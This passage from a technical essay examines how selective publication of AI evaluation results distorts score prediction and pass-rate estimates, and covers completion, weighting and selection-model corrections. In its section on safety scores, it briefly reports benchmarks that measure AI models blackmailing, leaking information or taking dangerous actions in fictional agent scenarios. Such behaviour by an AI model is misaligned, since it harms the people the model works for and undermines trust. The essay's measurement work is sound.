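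A stricter test used 27 models released between early and late 2025, each with more than 20 published scores. For each one, BenchPress learned only from older models and a few of the new model's own scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one score revealed, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. Part of this improvement occurs because the test counts each revealed score as a prediction with zero error. For a model with 21 published scores, revealing ten leaves only 11 real predictions, so the median of all 21 errors is the smallest error among those 11. The same rule also lowers the error of about four points from five well-chosen benchmarks.

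Preferring figures from developers' release posts may make the table's scores too favourable. One sample record lists GPT-5.2's score on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition as 100%, from OpenAI's announcement, with 99% from the model card as an unused alternative. The paper puts the share of scores that come from developers at roughly half in one place and four in five in another. Either way, the test partly measures how well BenchPress predicts the figures that developers chose to announce.

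BenchPress also predicted scores in a table built from HELM, a public leaderboard run by researchers at Stanford. Its median error was 2.9 points, compared with 4.1 for a baseline that predicts each benchmark's median score. Scores therefore seem to follow shared patterns even when developers do not supply them.

### Why withheld scores are different

All of these tests hide a random selection of the scores already in the table. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that the real gaps are not random, which breaks an assumption behind the standard mathematical guarantees for the method. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) describes a newer program whose benchmark test has the same limitation. It covers only observed scores, because predictions for cells that were empty from the start can't be checked.

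An invented example shows how far the two kinds of missing score can differ. Suppose a model's scores are normally distributed around their predicted values with a standard deviation of 8 points. This is realistic, since a median error of 4.6 points would correspond to a standard deviation of about 7. Suppose also that the developer publishes every score above the model's true level and withholds those below it.

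The average of the upper half of a normal curve lies 0.8 standard deviations above the centre, so the published scores average 6.4 points above the model's true level. The withheld scores average 6.4 points below that level, so the predictions for them are 12.8 points too high on average.

| | Published scores | Withheld scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the model's true level | +6.4 | −6.4 |
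| Average of prediction minus actual score | 0 | +12.8 |
| Median error | 3.5 | 11.8 |
| Share inside an interval built to cover 90% of published scores | 90% | 4% |

A researcher who hid some of the published scores and predicted them from the rest would find a median error of 3.5 points and no tendency to predict too high or too low. Selective publication makes the method look more accurate than it is, because the published scores have a standard deviation of only 4.8 points. If the developer had published everything, the median error would have been 5.4 points.

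The last row of the table is relevant to how BenchPress rates the reliability of each prediction and puts a 90% interval around it. The program sets the width of these intervals using its errors on published scores that were hidden from it. If scores withheld from publication are systematically lower, the intervals can miss nearly all of them.

Milder selection causes smaller errors. If the developer publishes 80% of the scores above the true level and 40% of those below it, the estimated level is 2.1 points too high and predictions for the withheld scores are 5.3 points too high on average.

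The two factors can help when the cause of a low score also affects published results. Suppose a model handles long documents badly, and its developer publishes two of its five long-document scores. BenchPress will lower its predictions for the other three because the two published scores show the weakness. If the developer drops all five, the program has much less evidence of the weakness, and the penalty on large numbers pulls its predictions towards the scores of an ordinary model. Completion can correct for selection that depends on a weakness visible in the published scores, but not for the part of a bad result that could not be predicted from the other scores.

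The example also assumes that the other developers publish everything. If they all select results the same way, the benchmark averages are 6.4 points too high as well. Comparisons between their models may still be fair, because the errors cancel, but every predicted score is too high. A developer that published all its results would look 6.4 points worse than an equally good competitor.

### Simulations that hide wrong answers

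Latent-ability models apply a similar idea to individual questions. A common version, from a branch of educational testing called item response theory, gives the chance that a model answers a question correctly as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(aθ + b)),

where θ is the model's ability, b is how easy the question is, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1 and b = 0, a model of ability 0 has a 50% chance and a model of ability 2 has an 88% chance. The unknown abilities and question properties are then estimated together from a table of right and wrong answers.

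Qu and colleagues developed a fast way to fit this model and tested it on simulated tables with known true values, typically for 1,000 AI models and 1,000 questions. One test made answers missing not at random. For each question, the program decided at random whether to delete all the wrong answers. They meant this to imitate questions that trigger an AI model's safety refusals or fall outside what the models can handle.

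The method still ranked the models well and estimated the underlying scores accurately, while the widely used package mirt failed to return estimates. This is encouraging, but the simulation resembles selective publication in just one way: only failures go missing.

The main difference is that the simulation treats all models alike. Suppose model A answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and model B answers 60, and the simulation picks 30 questions and deletes both models' wrong answers to them. If the wrong answers are spread evenly, A loses 6 of its 20 and B loses 12 of its 40. A's visible accuracy rises from 80% to 85% and B's from 60% to 68%. Both scores are now too high, but A stays ahead. Now suppose instead that A's developer publishes every answer and B's publishes only the correct ones. B then ranks above A, with a visible accuracy of 100% to A's 80%.

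The simulation also leaves many questions with all their answers, and the good ranking probably depends mostly on those. On the other questions, only correct answers remain, so they no longer show how hard the question was. A developer that withholds all its failures leaves no complete questions for its own model, although other developers' results may still show how hard each test is.

The theory behind these methods usually assumes an even milder pattern of missing scores. Huang and Gu (2026), in *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference*, prove that a related method gives valid confidence intervals for abilities and for missing entries, even when most of the table is empty. Their proof assumes that every entry has the same chance of being observed, independently of the others. Selective publication violates this assumption, so the intervals can be narrow and still miss the true values. In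 the earlier example, 20 published scores would give an estimate that is 6.4 points too high, with a 95% interval of about 2 points either side.

### Modelling publication together with the scores

BenchPress and Qu and colleagues' method fit only the scores or answers they can see. An alternative is to treat an empty cell as evidence too. Let f(y) be the probability of a score y according to the score-prediction model, and let π(y) be the reporting probability for that score. The analyst then fits both at once, using

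- for a published score y: f(y) × π(y)
- for an empty cell: the average of 1 − π(y) over all the scores the model might have received.

Statisticians call this a selection model. Take the developer that publishes 80% of scores above the model's true level and 40% of those below, and suppose that level is 70. An analyst who knew the level would predict 70 for an empty cell before considering why it is empty. But 60% of the low scores are missing and only 20% of the high ones, so the missing score has a 75% chance of being below 70, and the best prediction falls to 66.8.

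Finding π is difficult because a high true level with little selection can produce much the same published scores as a lower level with strong selection. An assumption about the shape of the scores, like Galton's about the horses' times, may distinguish the two cases, but the published scores alone cannot confirm that assumption.

Third-party results offer a better way to estimate π. Suppose outsiders test a developer's downloadable models and get 200 results, 100 above the level predicted from the outsiders' own scores and 100 below it. If the developer published its own figures for 40 of the first group and 20 of the second, it was twice as likely to publish favourable results. An analyst could put those rates, 40% and 20%, into the selection model or use them to give under-reported results more weight. However, the rates might not apply to the developer's private tests or to models that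 outsiders cannot run.

The analyst would need to exclude tests that the developer could not have run, as with the catalogue of evaluations. More than three-quarters of the BenchPress table is empty, and treating every gap as possible concealment would make developers look far more selective than they are.

### Deleting low scores on purpose

A direct test of a prediction method would take a complete set of third-party results, delete the low scores and measure how well the method recovers them. No one appears to have published such a test for AI evaluations, although suitable data now exist. For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety, and released the scores. Because they ran the tests themselves, no developer decided which results to include.

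The test could go as follows:

1. Set a bar for each benchmark, such as the score of an earlier model from the same company or the median of all the models.
2. Choose some of the companies and delete their models' scores below the bar.
3. In a second copy of the table, delete the same number of those companies' scores at random.
4. Complete both tables and compare the predictions with the deleted scores.
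5. Repeat with milder rules, such as deleting 60% of the scores below the bar and 20% of those above it, and with more of the companies selecting.

The most useful result would be the average of prediction minus actual score, because a median error does not show whether the predictions are too high. This average should be near zero when scores are deleted at random. If it were also near zero when low scores are deleted, the published results would contain enough information to reveal the hidden weaknesses. If it were instead close to the gap between the published and deleted scores, the method would mostly be treating the missing results as if they were like the published ones. The researcher could then add a selection model and measure how much of the error it removed.

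The test would still be easier than the real problem, because the researcher would know the rule for deleting scores. Desai and colleagues also left out tests that require several turns of conversation or human marking, so the researcher could not use their data to check how well a method predicts results on long tasks or in trials with people.

Missing scores that were later published would provide another check. Zeng and Papailiopoulos released one version of their table from May 2026 and a larger one from August. Outside testers may have filled some of the cells that were empty in May. Comparing those scores with the May predictions would show whether BenchPress tends to be too optimistic about results that developers did not report. Zeng and Papailiopoulos reran their usual test on the August table, but they again hid scores at random. The newly filled cells would not be a random sample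 of the gaps, however, because outsiders choose what to test.

### From capability scores to safety scores

Developers publish far more capability scores than safety scores, so completion would be especially useful if capability scores predicted safety scores. The BenchPress table contains little evidence on this because it has only one benchmark in its safety category. That benchmark was the hardest to predict from any other single benchmark. Its strongest correlation was 0.62, with a programming test, while the typical benchmark correlated at 0.97 with at least one other. Some of the high correlations are based on as few as five models, so the contrast may be exaggerated.

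Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in a large set of benchmark results appeared to be a stand-in for model size. Larger models tend to do better on most capability tests, so a model's score on one is a good guide to its score on another. Safety scores may be harder to predict because whether a model refuses a harmful request also depends on how its developer trained it to behave.

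The correlation between capability and safety scores varies widely between safety tests. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of its tests, R-Judge, a model reads records of AI agents at work and labels each one safe or unsafe. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had a correlation of 0.71 with accuracy averaged over the safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 with the share of safe records correctly recognised. The choice of scoring rule alone could therefore determine whether safety looks predictable from capability.

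On another test, which measured how often models avoided blackmail or leaking information in fictional scenarios, models with better knowledge scores tended to do worse (a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models). A completion method that learned mainly from capability tests would predict that the strongest models do best on this test, and would tend to be wrong.

These correlations are also unstable in small samples. The 0.16 correlation was 0.85 when Wang and colleagues had tested only nine models. A correlation of −0.64 between two safety tests on seven models disappeared when they extended the comparison to 18. An analyst with published safety scores for seven or nine models could easily infer a pattern that doesn't exist.

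Other recent tests found little connection between capability and safety. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined AI agents are to take dangerous actions, reported a correlation of about 0.10 between models' safety and their Chatbot Arena scores. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) rated 15 models on scenarios about human rights. Claude Opus 4.8's capability rating was 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6's, but its average harm rating was 0.09 lower (higher is safer).

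Safety scores may not predict one another well either. Desai and colleagues grouped benchmarks by what they are supposed to measure and found that benchmarks in the same safety group often ranked models quite differently. The bias test BBQ, when scored by accuracy, agreed more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark in recent commercial releases. BenchPress might predict a missing BBQ score quite well from a model's reasoning results, but neither the prediction nor the actual score would be a good guide to how the model does on other bias tests.

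Prediction may work better for dangerous capabilities than for behaviour. Tests of whether a model can solve virology problems or exploit software flaws measure capability, so published results in biology or programming could help predict a withheld score. Predictions based on a product announcement would tend to overstate the hazard, which is the safer mistake, while those based on a selective risk report would understate it.

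## Reweighting results by their chance of being published

An analyst who knows how likely a developer was to publish each result can correct the published pass rate without predicting any scores. The method, inverse-probability weighting, weights each published result by one divided by its probability of being published. If a developer publishes one failure in ten, each published failure counts as ten, representing itself and nine that the developer withheld.

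*Combining Multiple Imputation and Inverse-Probability Weighting* describes the method as rebalancing the complete cases so that they represent the whole sample. Survey researchers use the same kind of weights when they have sampled some groups more heavily than others. The correction in the earlier example of the slow translators in effect used such weights too, counting each published programming result as 30/24 = 1.25 evaluations and each result in a less common language as 20/5 = 4.

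### The estimator

Number the evaluations that the developer ran from 1 to N. Let Y be 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and let π be the reporting probability. As before, R is 1 for a published result and 0 for an unpublished one. Then

estimated pass rate = (1/N) × the sum of (R × Y / π) over all N evaluations.

Unpublished results drop out of the sum because their R is 0, but the estimate is still right on average. If a developer could repeat its publication decisions many times, R would average π for each evaluation, so R/π would average 1 and each evaluation's average contribution would be its own Y. If N is unknown, the analyst can instead divide by the sum of the weights R/π, which averages N because each weight averages 1.

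Suppose a developer runs 100 evaluations and its model passes 60. It publishes each pass with probability 0.9 and each failure with probability 0.1.

| | Passes | Failures | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All evaluations run | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Published | 54 | 4 | 93% |
| Published, after weighting | 54/0.9 = 60 | 4/0.1 = 40 | 60% |

The correction depends heavily on the assumed publication probability of 0.1. If the developer actually publishes failures with probability 0.02, only 0.8 failures appear on average. An analyst who still uses 0.1 counts that as 8 failures and gets 60/68, or about 88%. If the developer never publishes failures, the analyst has none to reweight, so the estimate is 100% whatever weight the analyst uses.

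If the total were stated, the analyst could check that the weights add up to about 100. A sum of 68 would mean that at least one probability was wrong. The analyst could also ignore the published failures and estimate the number of failures by subtracting the 60 estimated passes from 100. But this wouldn't show how bad the failures were or which subjects they were in, and no weighting could either if no failures were published.

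The estimate is noisy even with correct weights, because all 40 estimated failures come from about four published ones. By chance, the developer could easily publish as few as one failure or as many as eight. With 54 published passes, one published failure would give a weighted pass rate of 86%, and eight would give 43%.

### Three conditions

Dunn and Beltran list the conditions under which weighting works when the analyst has to base the probabilities on observed features:

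1. The analyst has measured the causes of selection well enough to know or estimate each reporting probability.
2. Once those causes are allowed for, selection does not depend on the result.
3. Positivity holds, meaning that every kind of result has some chance of being published.

The second condition is the definition of missing at random. *A Robust Classifier under Missing-Not-At-Random Sample Selection Bias* (Mai, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes weighting as a common way to handle data missing at random and proposes a different method for data missing not at random.

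The 100-evaluation example breaks the second condition because the developer uses each result to decide whether to publish it. Weighting works there only because the example includes separate reporting probabilities for passes and failures. As in the 50-evaluation case, an analyst can't work these out from the published results. An analyst who knew how many evaluations were run, but not the developer's rule for publishing them, would see 58 results out of 100 and give each a reporting probability of 0.58. Because all the weights would be equal, the estimate would stay at 93%.

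Weighting by features can make the estimate worse. Suppose a developer runs 50 programming tests and passes 40, and runs 50 translation tests and passes 20. It publishes 40 programming results, chosen without regard to score, of which 32 are passes. It publishes only 5 translation results, all passes. The true pass rate is 60%, but the published rate is 37 out of 45, or 82%. Weighting by subject raises the estimate to 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 100% = 90%. The developer published few translation results because it picked only successes, and the weighting counts each of those successes ten times.

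Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, found the same effect in a simulation. Selection depended partly on observed variables and partly on a hidden factor that was strongly correlated (0.9) with the unpredictable part of the outcome. Howe trained neural networks on the selected data. In regions where selection was rare, intervals meant to contain 90% of outcomes contained 64.4% without weighting and only 43.1% with weights based on the exact selection probabilities given the observed variables. The problem disappeared when the hidden factor had no connection with the outcome.

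### An AI evaluation with the full answer known

Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, provide a rare test on AI models in which the missing results are available. To study whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, researchers sometimes change one step of a problem and check whether the answer changes accordingly. Some score only the problems the model originally got right. Pan and Pan used arithmetic problems for which a program could calculate the correct answer after any change, so they could score every problem.

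The model GLM-5.3 responded correctly to the change on 50.7% of 1,000 problems, and on 58.1% of those it had originally solved. Pan and Pan weighted the solved problems by the estimated chance of solving a problem with the same number of operations. Two versions of this weighting removed only 23% and 34% of the gap, leaving the estimate at about 56%. The model was less likely to solve problems with more operations, and less likely to respond correctly to the change in them. But the number of operations didn't explain most of the link between solving a problem and responding correctly to the change.

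The gap was also positive for the other three models with imperfect accuracy, ranging from 1.6 to 6.0 points, though two of those gaps could be due to chance. Part of each gap came from counting missing or unreadable answers as wrong.

Researchers chose the filter in this case, and no developer was hiding anything. But the formula that Pan and Pan derive for the gap applies equally to publication:

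published pass rate − true pass rate = covariance of Y and R / P(R = 1).

The covariance is the average of Y × R minus the product of the averages of Y and R. In the 100-evaluation example, it is 0.54 − 0.60 × 0.58 = 0.192. Dividing by 0.58 gives 0.33, the difference between 93% and 60%. Weighting by features removes only the part of the covariance that those features explain.

### Results that never had a chance of appearing

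Dunn and Beltran write about drug-safety models, which predict whether a compound will harm people. Chemists have long discarded some kinds of compound before full testing because of safety worries, so the models have few or no test results for those compounds to learn from. Generative AI now proposes similar compounds. They propose REGARD (Reassessing Evidence, Guardrails, and Authority for Responsible Discovery), a procedure for deciding whether the old evidence still justifies relying on the model.

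It separates three risks, each of them the model's average error over a different set of compounds. The *observed* risk covers compounds with accessible test results. The *historical* risk covers everything that chemists proposed, including what they discarded. The *intended-use* risk covers the compounds the model will actually have to judge. To connect them, Dunn and Beltran add an intermediate quantity, the error on the new compounds under the old conditions of use:

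intended use − observed = (intended use − new compounds, old conditions) + (new compounds, old conditions − historical) + (historical − observed).

In an invented example, the error rate is 5% as observed, 12% historically, 18% for new compounds under old conditions and 20% in intended use. The 15-point gap between the observed rate and the rate in intended use consists of 7 points from selection, 6 from the change in compounds and 2 from changed conditions. Dunn and Beltran point out that this division is only arithmetic, since the published record alone is not enough to determine any of the three parts. The split between compounds and conditions also depends on which change is calculated first, but the selection part does not.

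For an AI model, the corresponding sets would be the published evaluations, the whole evaluation suite and the tasks that customers give the model. Weighting addresses only the difference between the first two. Even a perfectly weighted pass rate would describe the suite, and could still be a poor guide to how well the model performs customers' tasks.

Dunn and Beltran also express the chance of observing an outcome as the product of the chances of passing each stage, from synthesis to final testing, and the chance that a completed result becomes accessible. If a developer runs half of the relevant tests and publishes a fifth of what it runs, the overall probability is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If any factor is zero, the overall probability is also zero, so a promise to publish every completed result cannot make up for tests that the developer never runs.

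In Dunn and Beltran's hypothetical example, compounds with a certain worrying feature make up 8% of historical proposals but only 1% of the compounds that reached definitive testing. If someone kept records of the proposals, an analyst could restore the 8% by counting each tested compound with the feature about 8.6 times as heavily as each one without it. That would be sound if the few tested compounds with the feature were typical of the untested ones. If a strict rule had kept every compound with the feature from being tested, there would be no results to weight, and they conclude that only outside evidence or further assumptions could make up for the missing results.

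A strict rule of this kind can apply regardless of the result. A company that never publishes tests about biological weapons, whether the scores are good or bad, meets the second condition but breaks the third. Reweighting can't recover its missing results any more than it can recover those of a company that hides every failure.

Dunn and Beltran stress that the lack of results does not show that the discarded compounds were dangerous, since chemists may have dropped them for outdated or commercial reasons. Their remedies are new tests aimed at the gap, independent confirmation, or limits on which decisions can be based on the model alone. Failed compounds can be useful for such tests. Dunn and Beltran cite a study of 51 compounds that a drug company had abandoned because of liver toxicity. At least one of two laboratory tests flagged 38 of them, and neither flagged the other 13. A collection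 of only successful drugs could not have revealed those 13 misses. REGARD is still a proposal, with a trial outlined but not reported.

### Probabilities close to zero

Weighting also becomes unreliable as the probability approaches zero, because the weights and the variance of the estimate can grow without limit. *Inverse-Probability-Weighted Wavelet Estimation of Regression Derivatives Under Missing-at-Random Responses* therefore requires every probability to stay above a fixed minimum.

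*Observed Clinical and Operational Factors Are Associated with Biomarker Test Utilization* looked at hospital patients tested for respiratory viruses, only some of whom also had blood tests for heart damage and other complications. For one heart marker, 8.01% of the measured results were abnormal. Weighting the results to represent the unmeasured patients raised this to 11.06%. The largest weights were about 36 times the typical one, and the 4,608 measurements carried as much information as 1,363 equally weighted ones. Analysts often cap extreme weights to make the estimate less variable, but here capping lowered it to 8.61%, which undid four-fifths of the correction. For another marker, 626 cases had an estimated chance of measurement below 1%, and only three of them were measured.

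If a developer published 1% of its failures on hazard tests, a reader would be in much the same position. Each published failure would count as 100, so one more or one fewer could change the conclusion.

### Where weighting has worked

Liu and Kashima (2022), in *Chemical property prediction under experimental biases*, tested weighting on four chemical datasets ranging from 643 to about 250,000 molecules. They set aside a random 10% of each dataset for testing and drew a biased training set from the rest, with each molecule having on average a 10% chance of inclusion. They used four kinds of bias, which favoured molecules with fewer atoms, fewer single bonds, a larger energy gap (usually a sign of stability), or a higher value of the property that the model had to predict. They repeated each draw 30 times and covered 15 properties, though the energy-gap bias was possible only for QM9, a dataset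 of 134,000 small molecules.

One neural network learned to distinguish the biased set from the random one using chemical structure alone, which provided an estimate of each molecule's chance of inclusion. A second network then learned to predict the property, with each molecule's error divided by that estimated chance.

Weighting significantly reduced the error for five of QM9's 12 properties under all four kinds of bias, and for three more under three of the four. It was unreliable on the other four properties and the other three datasets, where it sometimes made predictions significantly worse. The gains on QM9 were larger in the two settings where the first network recognised the biased set more accurately (81% and 87%, against 76% and 79%). Liu and Kashima also tried a more elaborate method, which did better on most properties but gave no clear benefit on four energy properties where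 weighting had helped considerably.

The fourth kind of bias is the closest to selective reporting, because molecules with higher values were more likely to appear. Weighting could still help there because QM9's properties come from calculations on a molecule's structure, so a network given the structure has nearly all the information that determines the value. Selection on the value is then almost the same as selection on observed features. This does not carry over well to AI, because an evaluation's features predict a particular model's score much less well.

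Two other conditions were more favourable than they would be for a system card. Every molecule had some chance of inclusion, so positivity held, and Liu and Kashima had a random sample of the full collection for comparison. The study measured prediction errors for individual molecules, so it does not show how well weighting would recover an overall average or pass rate.

### Where reporting probabilities could come from

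An outsider can estimate a developer's reporting probabilities by running tests that the developer left out. Return to the 100 evaluations, and suppose that all of them are public and that the developer's model is open to anyone. The developer has published 54 passes and 4 failures, which leaves 42 tests. The outsider picks 21 of these at random, and the model passes 3 and fails 18. Each of these tests had a one-in-two chance of selection, so each counts as two, for an estimated 6 unpublished passes and 36 unpublished failures. The reporting probabilities are then 54/60 = 0.9 for passes and 4/40 = 0.1 for failures. (Dunn and Beltran suggest a similar check for drug compounds, a verification sample whose selection probabilities the researchers set themselves.)

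By then, the outsider already knows that the pass rate is about 60% and doesn't need the reporting probabilities. They are useful only for results that outsiders cannot check, such as those from private tests. Suppose the same developer publishes 27 passes and one failure on its own tests. The raw pass rate is 96%, but applying the weights from the public tests gives an estimated 30 passes and 10 failures, or 75%. This assumes that the developer reports private tests the way it reports public ones, although it can leave out a private failure without outsiders noticing. If it publishes private failures with probability 0.02, the one failure counts as 50 and the estimated pass rate falls to 38%.

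A model may also fail an omitted test only because the outsider used a worse prompt or allowed less time. The developer would then wrongly appear to have hidden a failure.

Reuel and colleagues found both a developer's score and an outsider's for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. These existing data are a poor basis for estimating reporting probabilities, because the developer published a score in every pair. The share published is therefore 100% for good and bad results alike.

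Pairs with a score from an outsider but none from the developer would be more informative. However, the developer's score may be missing only because nobody entered it in the collection, so someone would have to check the developer's own documents for each missing score.

If nobody can estimate the probabilities, an analyst can try a range of them. *Adjusting for Outcome Reporting Bias in Meta-analysis* (2026) describes this approach for medical studies that report some outcomes and omit others. It makes the reporting probability rise or fall smoothly with the result:

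P(reported) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + δ × result)).

A δ of zero means the result has no effect on reporting, and a larger δ means stronger selection. Analysts often try several values of δ and see how much the conclusion changes.

With simple passes and failures, and no stated total, only the ratio of the two reporting probabilities matters. For 54 published passes and 4 published failures, the range looks like this:

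| How many times likelier a pass is to be published | Weighted pass rate |
|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 93% |
| 3 | 82% |
| 9 | 60% |
| 20 | 40% |

The published results fit equally well whether the developer is three times or 20 times as likely to publish a pass as a fail. A reader can still conclude that the model passes most of the tests under the first assumption, but not under the second.

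### Combining weights with predictions

Doubly robust estimation combines weighting with predicted scores such as those from BenchPress. The analyst predicts a result for every evaluation, then uses the published results to correct the predictions:

estimate = the average over all N evaluations of [prediction + (R/π) × (result − prediction)].

The analyst needs only one of the two models, the one for predictions or the one for weights, to be correct. If the predictions are right on average, their errors cancel out and the weights hardly matter. If only the weights are right, the weighted errors still show how far off the predictions are across the whole suite, and adding them corrects the estimate. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) builds such an estimator for cases where past decisions determined which outcomes were recorded, assuming that selection depends only on observed features.

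In the 100-evaluation example, suppose the analyst predicts an 80% chance of passing for every test. Each published pass is 0.2 above its prediction, and each published failure is 0.8 below. With the correct weights, the errors add up to 60 × 0.2 − 40 × 0.8 = −20, or −0.2 per evaluation, which lowers the estimate from 80% to the true 60%. If the analyst instead uses a reporting probability of 0.58 for every result, which is all the features would support, the estimate rises to 93%.

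Having a second model helps little if both models come from the same selectively published record. Predictions learned from published scores are then too high for the withheld ones, and weights based on features don't account for why scores were withheld. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), a study of consumer panels in which language models stand in for people, tested this in a simulation. When selection depended only on observed features, the bias was negligible as long as at least one model was correct, although the 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time if the weights were wrong. When selection depended on the missing answer itself, the estimate was off by about 0.23 and the intervals almost never contained the true value, whichever models the analyst used, so the study advises analysts to abandon the approach in that case.

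## Modelling the publication threshold

When a developer publishes no failures to weight, an analyst can assume a shape for the whole distribution of scores, fit it to the published part and calculate the rest, as Galton did with trotting horses. If scores follow a bell curve and the developer publishes only those above 70, the analyst can roughly estimate the centre of the curve from how the published scores thin out above 70.

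### The published part of a bell curve

Suppose the scores are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the developer publishes every score above a threshold *c* and none below it. Then

average published score = μ + σ × λ((*c* − μ)/σ).

The function λ, known as the inverse Mills ratio, is the average of the part of a standard normal curve above a given point:

λ(*z*) = φ(*z*) / (1 − Φ(*z*)).

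Here φ(*z*) is the height of the curve at *z*, and Φ(*z*) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of *z*. The ratio is 0.80 at *z* = 0, 1.53 at *z* = 1 and 2.37 at *z* = 2.

The formula has two unknowns, μ and σ, so very different suites can have the same published average. The two invented suites below have a threshold of 70 and a scale with no upper or lower limit (percentages would need stretching near 0 and 100, as in BenchPress).

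| | Suite A | Suite B |
|---|---|---|
| True mean | 60 | 30 |
| True standard deviation | 15 | 22.5 |
| Share published | 25% | 4% |
| Average published score | 79 | 79 |
| Standard deviation of published scores | 7.4 | 8.1 |

For suite A, λ(0.67) is 1.27, and 60 + 15 × 1.27 = 79. For suite B, λ(1.78) is 2.18, and 30 + 22.5 × 2.18 = 79.

An analyst could tell the suites apart only by the spread of their published scores. With 20 scores, chance typically moves the measured standard deviation by about 1.6 points, more than twice the difference between the suites' 7.4 and 8.1. Separating the two reliably would take several hundred scores. Examining individual scores would not help, because for a normal curve with a known cut-off, the average and standard deviation of the scores contain all their information about μ and σ.

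The estimate can also fail completely. If the published average stays at 79 while the true mean μ keeps falling, the published standard deviation approaches 9, the distance from the threshold to the average. If 20 scores happen to have a standard deviation of 9 or more, the fit keeps improving as μ falls, so the calculation never converges.

Knowing how many evaluations the developer ran would solve this problem. If it published 20 of 80, the share above the threshold is 25%, and the formula gives a mean of about 60. If it published 20 of 530, the formula gives about 30. Knowing σ helps less, though it could perhaps be estimated from complete results for similar models. With σ fixed at 15, the estimate from 20 published scores is again 60, but the 95% range is about 47 to 73.

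The analyst also needs to know the threshold. If the developer used a single strict threshold, the lowest of suite A's 20 published scores would typically be within a point of it. If the developer set a different threshold for each evaluation, the analyst can't estimate them this way. Using the wrong threshold can cause a large error. For example, an analyst who knew that σ was 15 but took the threshold to be 60 instead of 70 would estimate suite A's mean as about 75.

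An analyst can handle a blurred threshold by setting a higher one. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025) analyses results from medical abstracts, which rarely include statistically insignificant findings. It models only the results beyond a cut-off and assumes that selection does not distort the distribution there. An analyst who suspected that suite A's developer published scores between 70 and 75 inconsistently could use only the scores above 75, which are about 13 of the 20.

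### When the curve has the wrong shape

In the malaria data, predictions depend heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution. Watson and colleagues' normal curve predicted 0.08 compounds with a pIC50 of 8 or more instead of 170, and it did not account for the cut-off.

The normal curve remains a poor model even after allowing for the cut-off. Truncating it at 5.7 and matching the average and spread of the published activities gives an underlying normal with a mean of about 5.84 and a standard deviation of about 0.62. This curve implies that roughly 59% of the screened compounds were active, but the true share was 0.68%. It also predicts only about six compounds at 8 or above.

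This failure occurred with 13,533 results from a single test and a known threshold, which are much better conditions than a system card offers. Watson and colleagues' heavier-tailed curve describes the published compounds better, but they used it only for compounds assumed to be active. Many curves could match the activities above 5.7 and differ completely below it.

### Selection models in meta-analysis

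Researchers who do meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, have worked on this problem for decades because journals prefer statistically significant findings. Their selection models, like the one for empty benchmark cells, combine a model of the results with a model of how publication depends on those results.

Hedges (1984), in *Estimation of Effect Size under Nonrandom Sampling*, considered the strictest case, in which only significant results are published, and worked out the distribution of those results and the effect size that makes them most likely. The model assumes that every study measures the same true effect, so results differ only by chance, and the expected chance variation can be calculated from each study's size. Knowing this variation removes one of the two unknowns in the truncated-normal formula.

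An AI developer would fit this statistical model if it repeatedly tested one AI system on fresh sets of 100 questions from the same bank. If the system's true accuracy were 60%, its scores would vary by chance with a standard deviation of 4.9 points. If the developer published only scores above 65%, the published scores would average about 68%, and an analyst could recover the true 60%. But true scores differ between benchmarks, and *Adjusting for Publication Bias in Meta-Analysis* (McShane, Böckenholt and Hansen, 2016) shows that wrongly assuming a single true effect makes the corrected average too high. Real differences are hard to avoid even in psychology experiments designed to be identical. In one project where 36 laboratories used the same materials, such differences accounted for an average of 40% of the variation in the nonzero effects.

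*Weight-function models* relax both assumptions by allowing true effects to vary, usually following a normal distribution, and allowing some statistically insignificant results to be published. Hedges proposed a version in 1992 in which the chance of publication changes in steps as the evidence gets stronger. The simplest form has one step. Results above the threshold have a relative chance of publication of 1, and those below it have a relative chance of *w*, which the analyst estimates from the data.

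The published failures make it possible to estimate *w*. Suppose a developer publishes 24 scores between 70 and 75 and 6 between 65 and 70. If the full distribution is smooth and fairly flat in that region, scores just above the bar were about four times as likely to be published as those just below it, so *w* is about 0.25. If the developer publishes no failures, *w* is zero and the model becomes a truncated curve again.

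McShane and colleagues tested a one-step model on simulated sets of 20 to 100 published studies, in which insignificant results were 10% or 25% as likely to be published as significant ones. When true effects varied, its estimates of the average were reasonable, but its 95% intervals were sometimes too narrow. The simulated effects followed the normal curve that the model assumed.

*Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (2026) simulated a large set of results and deleted half of the insignificant ones, so the true value of *w*, the probability of publishing an insignificant result relative to a significant one, was 0.5. When the model's assumptions roughly held, the estimate of *w* was 0.54. When a different distribution of effects broke those assumptions, with the same amount of deletion, the estimate wrongly implied that insignificant results were more likely to be published than significant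 ones. The correction then moved the estimated average effect further from the truth.

Another family of models, developed by the statistician John Copas and others, lets publication depend separately on a result's size and precision. McShane and colleagues report that the data often contain little information about the key parameters, so analysts mostly use these models to try out different assumptions. McShane and colleagues recommend using other selection models this way too, because the corrected average can change greatly with the assumed form of selection.

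### Repeating the published tests

*Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017) presents two ways to estimate selection without assuming a particular shape for the distribution of true effects. The first uses replications, in which other researchers repeat published experiments and report what they find whatever the outcome.

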